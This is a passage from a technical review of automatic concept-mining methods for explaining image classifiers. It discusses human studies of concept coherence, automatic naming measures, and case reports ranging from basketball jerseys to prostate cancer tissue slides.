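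ABC discards incoherent concepts and merges similar ones before anyone sees them. Bianchi and colleagues ran CRAFT with its default of ten concepts per class, and suggest that overlap between those concepts may have lowered its score. A CRAFT user who noticed the overlap could have asked for fewer concepts. In the HU-MCD study, SAM gave HU-MCD's highlighted regions clean outlines, which may have helped participants whether or not the clusters were better.

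Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested ACE but had no competing method of their own. They mainly studied part-prototype networks, which classify a photograph by comparing its regions with patches stored from the training images. They compared six such networks, with ACE as a baseline, on photographs of birds, cars, cats and dogs. All the methods used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet50.

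In one experiment, online workers saw patches from two methods side by side and marked one, both or neither as good. They accepted 53.25 per cent of ACE's patches, compared with 52 to 95 per cent for the other methods. The instructions told workers to imagine someone pointing to the patch and saying that the image shows a bird "because of this part". Workers would presumably reject a patch of sky, even if the network relied on sky to recognise birds. The score therefore measures how well ACE's concepts match people's reasons for choosing a class, rather than the network's.

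A second experiment tested more directly whether examples of a concept belong together. Workers saw two patches from the same ACE concept and judged whether they were conceptually close. They said yes in only 30.56 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of the seven methods, although the best reached only 42.98 per cent. Each pair appeared next to a pair from another method, but ACE's rate stayed between 26 and 33 per cent whichever method that was.

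This result is much worse than one would expect from ACE's intruder test. Judging two patches is harder than comparing six images, because a single pair gives a person little idea of which feature matters. A wing and a tail may look unrelated until a third example shows that both have the same barred pattern. The photographs, the network and the choice of patches also differed from those in the original study. Even so, the result from Davoodi and colleagues is a reason not to assume that the 99 per cent carries over to other networks and images.

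### Predicting the network's answers

People usually want concepts in order to understand what a network will do. *CRAFT* tests this directly, using a procedure that some of its developers had designed earlier for saliency maps. Participants study photographs together with the network's predictions and an explanation, and then try to predict the network's answers for new photographs. The three tasks involved a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a set of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and a classifier that confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The average accuracy over three sessions was:

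| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| Grad-CAM, a saliency map | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, with concepts located in each image | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

ACE helped people predict the biased classifier's outputs, but a saliency map helped more. ACE made little difference for the leaves. For the foxes, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, people did worse with ACE than with no explanation, and no other method gave a clear improvement.

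The comparison between ACE and the concepts-only version of CRAFT is the fairest in the table, because neither shows where a concept occurs in a particular photograph. CRAFT led by 14 points on the huskies and wolves and by 6 on the leaves. As with the other studies, CRAFT's developers ran this one. But the test is stricter than an intruder or matching task, because a coherent, easily named concept helps only if people can learn something from it about the network's predictions.

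The fox example also shows that a concept can be understandable but of little use. Both species have ears, fur and a muzzle, so knowing that the network has a concept for ears does not explain why it confuses the two. A participant would need to know which difference between ears the network responds to, and a page of examples may not make that clear.

### What a shared name leaves open

If every participant calls a concept "wheel", they agree on what the examples show, but the network may be responding to something else the examples share. The segments may all be dark, round and seen from the side, and in ACE they also have grey padding of a similar shape. People name the object because they usually notice objects and have words for them, but the network was not trained to separate the object from its colour, outline or background.

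A name can also be too broad. If the concept covers only wheels seen from the side, participants may still all call it "wheel". Someone who relies on that name will wrongly expect the network to respond in the same way to wheels seen from other angles. Participants cannot detect this mistake from the examples, which show only wheels seen from the side.

A concept's name, such as "wheel", can be tested as a hypothesis. A researcher could collect new photographs of wheels from many angles, along with round dark objects that are not wheels, and check which of them produce activations close to the concept. A matching task is only a partial test, because it starts from regions that the mining method has already assigned to a concept. It can show that people understand those assignments, but not whether the concept leaves out other wheels.

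Agreement on a concept's name also doesn't show that the concept is important. In the experiment with coloured shapes, students agreed on names for shapes that had no effect on the labels. *CRAFT* likewise warns that concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily those a network uses. It relies on a separate importance calculation to identify the ones the network uses.

The opposite case is a pattern that the network uses but that has no name, such as a particular combination of texture and lighting. Participants would give such a concept different names or call it unrecognisable, and a study would count this as a failure of the mining method, even though the method may have described the network correctly.

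In the ICE experiments, PCA preserved the network's predictions best, but people found its concepts hardest to match. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PCA's directions are efficient for rebuilding activations but less meaningful, because some of them point towards negative values, which mean little in a network whose activations are never negative. The matching scores alone are not enough to tell whether the unnamed concepts are products of PCA, as this explanation implies, or patterns that the network uses.

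A developer can improve a method's score in a human study by leaving out concepts that people find confusing. ACE's trimming and ABC's filter both tend to remove such concepts. The remaining ones are easier to understand, but a user may wrongly believe that they cover everything the network relies on. A study would be more informative if it also reported how many concepts the method discarded and how much of the network's behaviour the remaining ones explain.

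### Automatic substitutes for human judges

Human studies cost money, and developers cannot repeat one every time they change a setting. Several teams have therefore automated part of the work, starting with the comparison of names.

Counting identical answers requires someone to decide whether "head" and "face" are synonyms. Zhang and colleagues avoided this decision with GloVe, which represents each word as a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it in text. They averaged the cosine similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same concept. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the average was 0.59 for NMF, 0.56 for k-means and 0.52 for PCA. These differences were not statistically significant, although people matched almost twice as many regions correctly with NMF as with PCA.

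GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, even if they mean different things. For example, "black" and "white" have similar vectors, and so do "wheel" and "door", which both appear in texts about cars. Participants who disagree completely about a concept may still get a fairly high score because all their words concern the same kind of object.

The scores also depend on the subject of the photographs. On the bird images, NMF and k-means both scored 0.70, higher than either did on ImageNet. Birds have relatively few parts that a non-expert can name, so people are likely to repeat the same words. PCA on birds and NMF on ImageNet both scored 0.59, but people matched 57 per cent of regions correctly for PCA and 74 per cent for NMF.

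Grobrügge and colleagues added a useful baseline by also comparing the names of different concepts within a class:

| Similarity of names | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different participants | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Different concepts of the same class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Difference | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

MCD scores slightly higher than ACE in the first row. Ranking the three methods by the difference between the rows gives the same order as the matching task. MCD's difference of 0.03 shows that people described its separate concepts in almost the same terms. Three methods are too few to establish that the measure works in general. The scores also leave out the most confusing half of ACE's and MCD's concepts, because participants named only the concepts they found recognisable.

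De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, compared the names participants gave to concepts using a sentence encoder, a more recent kind of network that turns whole phrases into vectors. They tested LCBM, a classifier that learns its concepts during training, so their results do not apply directly to concepts mined from a finished network. The 72 participants looked for intruders, chose images to complete a set, and named concepts. They scored up to 25 points higher at finding intruders and up to 64 points higher at completing sets with LCBM than with an earlier method, BotCL, and the similarity of names was up to 0.35 higher. Comparing names automatically can apparently detect a large difference between methods, but the ICE results suggest that it may miss differences that still matter to users.

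These measures still need people to supply the names. Bianchi and colleagues measure coherence without people, as the average cosine similarity between the activations of a concept's patches. In the two examples they show, the classes "volcano" and "pineapple", the only concept below the threshold was also the one whose images seemed to them to have little in common.

They chose the threshold by looking at such examples, so the agreement is partly built in. A more basic limitation is that the measure computes similarity from the network's own activations. If the network represents wheels and road signs similarly, a concept that mixes them will get a high score, and human judges are most needed in such cases.

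A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, could name or rate the concept from the examples without using those activations. Bianchi and colleagues mention automatic naming as future work. De Santis and colleagues also consider it, but warn that such models may do poorly where they lack knowledge of the subject. People often want to discover concepts without labels in these same cases, because nobody has a list of the right concepts.

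Their experiments suggest that automatic labels can be unreliable. The researchers tested an existing method that takes its concept labels from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The method's predicted concepts matched human annotations with F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.58 on five collections. For one collection, which consisted of pairs of handwritten digits, the researchers gave CLIP captions with exactly the right concepts, such as "this image contains the digit 4". The F1 score was still only 0.50, while LCBM reached 0.81 without any concept labels.

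CLIP dates from 2021, and newer vision-language models are far more capable, so its scores probably don't show how well a current model would do on ordinary photographs. But when Goldberg and colleagues tested a more recent Llama model in 2025, asking it directly also detected concepts less well than using cluster centres from its own activations. Neither experiment asked a model to name a group of examples, which may be easier than finding a concept in a single cluttered image.

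Better vision-language models would not remove the problem with names. Given the same images of wheels as a human participant, a model will probably also answer "wheel", whatever the network is responding to. It might even give the same answer every time, which would look like perfect agreement between judges but would only show that one model is consistent.

The matching task would be a better use of such a model. Researchers could give it the highlighted region and the five candidate concepts, then compare its answers with people's answers to the same questions. If the model made mistakes on the same concepts as people, developers could use it to screen new versions of a method and reserve human participants for the final test. Agreement on the average score would not be enough, because a model could reach 43 per cent by succeeding on concepts that confuse people and failing on ones they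 find obvious. For instance, it might recognise bird markings that most participants cannot name.

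## Case reports: what mined concepts have been used for

Researchers have mined concepts mainly to find out what a particular network learned, and occasionally to build something with the concepts. The findings are often surprising and easy to understand, but few come with a test of whether the network relies on the concept.

### Jerseys, hands and cables

In ACE's best-known finding, players' jerseys ranked above the ball in importance for the class "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training photographs of the class and saw a jersey in 48 of them.

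This count supports the claim that jerseys and the label "basketball" often appear together in the data, so a network could reduce its training errors by using jerseys. But it does not explain why jerseys outrank the ball, which also appears in nearly every photograph. That would require knowing how often jerseys appear in other classes. If volleyball players wear similar ones, a jersey is a poor way to tell the two sports apart.

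The count also says nothing about whether the network relies on jerseys, since it would be the same for a network that ignored them. The TCAV score does concern the network, but correlated concepts can mislead it. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe an example by Goyal and colleagues, in which all vertical lines are red and all horizontal ones green. Colour gets a high TCAV score even if the network has learned to recognise the lines. Goyal and colleagues propose measuring a causal effect instead:

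$$\mathrm{CaCE}(c, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(x \mid do(c=1))] - \mathbb{E}[f(x \mid do(c=0))]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and $do(c=1)$ and $do(c=0)$ mean adding the concept to an image and removing it, without changing anything else. For jerseys, this would require pairs of photographs that differ only in what the players are wearing.

Ghorbani and colleagues also report that, in the stitching experiment, the network recognised "basketball" in images made by scattering pieces of jersey over a blank background. This suggests that jerseys can be enough for the network to recognise the class, but the experiment used the four most important concepts of each class, so some images may have contained other clues. It does not show that the network needs jerseys when a ball is visible. A simple test would be to show the network photographs of a ball without players and of players without a ball.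 Hiding only the jerseys would also give stronger evidence than a TCAV score.

Other findings from ACE seem less surprising. The word "Police" mattered for police vans but the asphalt did not, and a carousel's lights mattered more than its seats. These claims are based on the same kind of score as the one about jerseys, but readers are less likely to question results they expected.

Grobrügge and colleagues found human hands among HU-MCD's concepts for "tailed frog", presumably because many of the photographs show someone holding the animal. They call this a spurious correlation, meaning that hands accompany the class without being part of it. But hands can form a cluster whenever they recur in the photographs and the network represents them differently from frogs, even if they hardly affect the frog score. HU-MCD can calculate how much the hands contribute to the score in each image, and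 Grobrügge and colleagues recommend doing so. Their deletion results are averages over ten classes, so they do not show how hiding the hands affects the frog predictions.

Bianchi and colleagues used ABC to explain why the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of a volcano as a traffic light. They took concepts mined from the class "traffic light" and applied Visual-TCAV, which estimates how much each concept contributed to a class score and maps where the concept appears in the image. The concept that contributed most had examples of traffic lights hanging from cables, and the map highlighted electricity cables in the volcano photograph. The second had examples of cars on a road, and the map placed it at the bottom of the picture. Both concepts also contributed to the score for "pole", the network's third choice.

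The maps make this account more convincing than a list of concepts would, because they show specific objects that someone could remove. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training set may have too few images of volcanoes in cities, and that the network associates roads and cables with traffic lights. They did not count such images or report what the network predicts when the cables are painted out, though either check would be easy.

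### ConceptExplainer and the mislabelled tigers

Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool that lets people without expertise in deep learning browse concepts mined by ACE. It explains GoogLeNet, an older network than the one in the original ACE experiments. By default, it samples and segments images as ACE does, but sorts the activations at layer "mixed4c" into 10 clusters per class instead of ACE's 25. It then trains 20 CAVs for each cluster, averages their TCAV scores and drops clusters that fail TCAV's significance test.

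Huang and colleagues obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes. Ten clusters per class would have given 1,430, so about 15 per cent were lost. Because 1,211 concepts are too many to read through easily, the tool clusters them again across classes. This can group the stripes of zebras and lionfish together, for example, and show the user which patterns different classes share.

Ten people tried the tool, nine of them graduate students in computer science. In sessions averaging 86 minutes, they examined single classes, compared pairs of classes that the network confuses, and looked for concepts shared by seven kinds of vehicle. They then explored freely.

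The most useful discovery was a set of apparently mislabelled images. GoogLeNet classified 11 images labelled "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, as tigers, and Huang and colleagues say that the images do appear to show tigers. A couple of participants noticed the wrong labels unprompted. One of them first wondered why a concept for "tiger cat" showed tiger stripes, and then found the tigers in the photographs.

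Unlike the claim about jerseys, this finding can be confirmed by looking at the pictures. But it is a fact about the dataset, and the user may not have needed concepts to discover it, since the tool also lists misclassified images and anyone who opened that list would have seen the tigers. Huang and colleagues did not compare their tool with a version without concepts.

Participants rated the tool as easy to understand and learn, but the study did not measure whether their conclusions about the network were correct. Some got stuck on concepts with no uniform pattern. Four had trouble linking concepts to segments in individual images. Others asked questions the tool could not answer, such as why the letters "police" counted against a police van, or why taxis were classified correctly although all their concepts had a negative influence.

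The question about police vans is interesting because Ghorbani and colleagues had reported the lettering as important. The results may not conflict, since they come from different networks and layers, and the participant may have been looking at a single photograph. For the vehicles as a group, Huang and colleagues found that GoogLeNet gave more weight to windows and the sides of cars than to wheels or headlights, whereas the tyre was among the most important concepts in the original ACE results for police vans. A finding about one network should therefore be retested before anyone applies it to another.

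### ACEM: mined concepts as training labels

ACEM turns mined concepts into part of a new classifier. Jain (2023), in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)*, starts from concept embedding models, which first predict the concepts in an image and then use them to predict its class. A user can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the answer changes. These models normally need people to label the concepts in every training image, and ACEM generates the labels instead:

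1. It runs ACE's segmentation, clustering and trimming on each class. It skips the TCAV scores, because the classifier to be explained does not exist yet.
2. It treats each concept as a sphere in latent space. The cluster's centre is the middle of the sphere, and the distance to the furthest remaining segment is its radius.
3. It clusters the centres from all classes with k-means, so that similar concepts from different classes become one.
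4. It labels an image as containing a concept if one of the image's segments falls inside a sphere belonging to the image's own class.
5. It trains a concept embedding model on these labels.

Jain tested ACEM on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task is to add the two numbers, and on photographs of 200 bird species. The alignment score measures how closely a model's internal representation follows human concept labels, and higher is better. The results for the version that clusters GoogLeNet's activations were:

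| Model | Accuracy, digits | Alignment, digits | Accuracy, birds | Alignment, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, human labels | 0.953 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| ACEM, mined labels | 0.947 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.928 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the digits, ACEM comes close to the model with human labels. But the ordinary network already has an alignment score of 0.95 without learning any concepts, so mining added only 0.01. On the birds it added 0.02, and Jain warns that those scores are approximations based on a subset of the concepts.

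Another of Jain's experiments raises doubts about the mined labels. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector, which can carry information that the label lacks. A concept bottleneck model, an earlier design, passes on only a prediction for each concept. Switching to the bottleneck model on the digits reduced accuracy from 0.953 to 0.931 with human labels, but from 0.947 to 0.735 with mined ones. Apparently the mined labels leave out much of the information the task requires, and the vectors supply it. ACEM's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are good.

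The labelling rule can also introduce errors. If "white wing" forms a cluster for gulls but not for terns, ACEM will label the white wings of gulls and miss those of terns, so the resulting concept will partly mean "gull".

Jain suspects that background concepts cause the lower accuracy on birds. For one black-footed albatross, ACEM predicted concepts including the bird's face, its plumage and water. Jain considers water reasonable evidence for a seabird, but a model that learns to use it may fail on an albatross photographed on land. Unlike ACE, which would have given water a TCAV score, ACEM gives all mined concepts equal importance. It can therefore build a shortcut into the new classifier, although the user can see the shortcut.

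### Tissue slides and scans

Mining is attractive in medicine because a network may use patterns that no doctor has named. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* notes that medical imaging has made little use of concept-based explanations, possibly because users must supply example images. Mining removes that requirement, but *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* warns that the extracted concepts may be neither intuitive nor meaningful.

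In *Predicting biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer with artificial intelligence* (2022), Pinckaers, van Ipenburg and colleagues used a variant of ACE to look for such patterns. They trained networks on small tissue samples from 503 patients at one hospital to predict how soon signs of prostate cancer would return after surgery. Pathologists usually judge this risk partly by Gleason patterns, which describe how far the tumour's growth departs from well-formed glands. They tested the networks on 182 other patients from the same hospital, pairing each patient whose cancer returned with a similar patient who had the same Gleason sum and had not relapsed by that date. The networks' score was still associated with recurrence (odds ratio 3.28 per unit), so it contained information beyond the Gleason sum.

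To identify this information, they cut the samples into square patches and clustered the patches' activations from one of the networks into 15 groups. Each patch filled a ninth of the network's input, and padding filled the rest. They ranked the clusters by the average score of the tissue samples the patches came from, instead of using TCAV.

A pathologist on the team looked at 25 random patches from each cluster without knowing the patients' details or the network's predictions. Random patches represent a cluster better than the 40 most central segments that ACE shows. The clusters linked to early recurrence showed mainly Gleason pattern 4 and some pattern 5, which are more aggressive. Those linked to late recurrence showed mainly pattern 3, with well-formed glands.

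This is reassuring evidence that the network's predictions follow known biology. But the aim was to find something that Gleason grading misses, and most of the clusters' visible content matched the existing grades. One possible lead was cribriform growth, sheets of tumour cells with sieve-like holes. It appeared in the cluster most strongly linked to early recurrence, and other researchers had recently suggested that it was important. Pinckaers and colleagues lacked the data to check whether it explained the network's extra predictive power. Their ranking also cannot separate a pattern from its surroundings, because a harmless patch gets a high score if it comes from a sample with an aggressive tumour.

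In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) mined concepts from a classifier that predicts whether a tumour is associated with human papillomavirus (HPV). The classifier divides a microscope slide into tiles and gives each tile a weight, called attention, that determines its influence on the prediction. CLEAR-HPV multiplies each tile's activation by this weight and sorts the results into ten concepts. It then describes the slide by the share of its tiles in each concept.

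The concepts include keratinizing tissue, which is more common in HPV-negative tumours, and basaloid tissue, which is often found in HPV-positive ones. Qin and colleagues tested how well the ten shares alone could predict HPV status on slides from 102 patients with head and neck cancer. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive slide scores higher than a random negative one. The original classifier had an AUC of 0.863, while the ten shares gave 0.843 with attention weighting and 0.889 without it. These differences are small compared with the variation between test runs.

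The ten concepts therefore keep most of the information needed for the prediction, but this does not show that the classifier uses them. When Qin and colleagues instead clustered the features that the classifier receives as input, the resulting concepts predicted HPV status about as well, with an AUC of 0.847, even though they did not depend on the trained classifier. Qin and colleagues argue that the ten concepts separate the two kinds of tumour more cleanly, which is a better reason to prefer them.

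*Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* shows why more than one expert should judge such concepts. It used related methods that generate images from a network's activations, and four pathologists annotated the images. They disagreed more about cancers that look alike than about clearly distinct tissues. The prostate study had only one pathologist, so it could not have revealed such disagreement.

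*MedConcept* (2026) mines concepts from abdominal CT scans with a sparse autoencoder and uses MedGemma, a medical language model, instead of an expert to classify each concept as present, absent or uncertain. When the evaluation expanded from the 25 strongest concepts per scan to 35, agreement fell moderately and uncertainty rose. Generic terms such as "patchy" are hard to verify if the radiologist's report is incomplete, so an "uncertain" verdict may reflect a gap in the report rather than a bad concept.

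Doctors have responded well to some concept-based explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found six studies with clinicians. The largest had 46 participants at six hospitals, who judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75 per cent of cases. Doctors already know these features, however, so the result may not extend to clusters that someone has to interpret first.

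Medical findings are harder to check than the industrial findings of Posada-Moreno and colleagues, where the defect was known in advance. A tissue cluster that matches no known pattern could be a discovery or an artefact.

### How the cases were selected

Mining can generate hypotheses that people might not have thought to test. Few users of TCAV would have collected pictures of jerseys to explain "basketball", or of hands to explain "tailed frog". But in most of these cases, only the team that reported the finding checked it.

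The cases also cannot show how often mined concepts mislead. Ghorbani and colleagues mined 100 classes with 25 clusters each, or 2,500 clusters before filtering, and discuss only a handful. If 1 per cent of the clusters suggested a surprising but false explanation, there would be 25 to choose from. A few of these could be published without any dishonesty, because researchers naturally pick striking examples. A researcher who mines a class and learns nothing, or who follows up a concept and finds that the network ignores it, has much less to write about.

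Researchers could estimate the error rate by testing a random sample of mined concepts. Before the tests, they would write down what each concept implies about the network. They would then edit the concept out of new photographs, compare the change in predictions with the change caused by similar edits elsewhere in the image, and publish every result.
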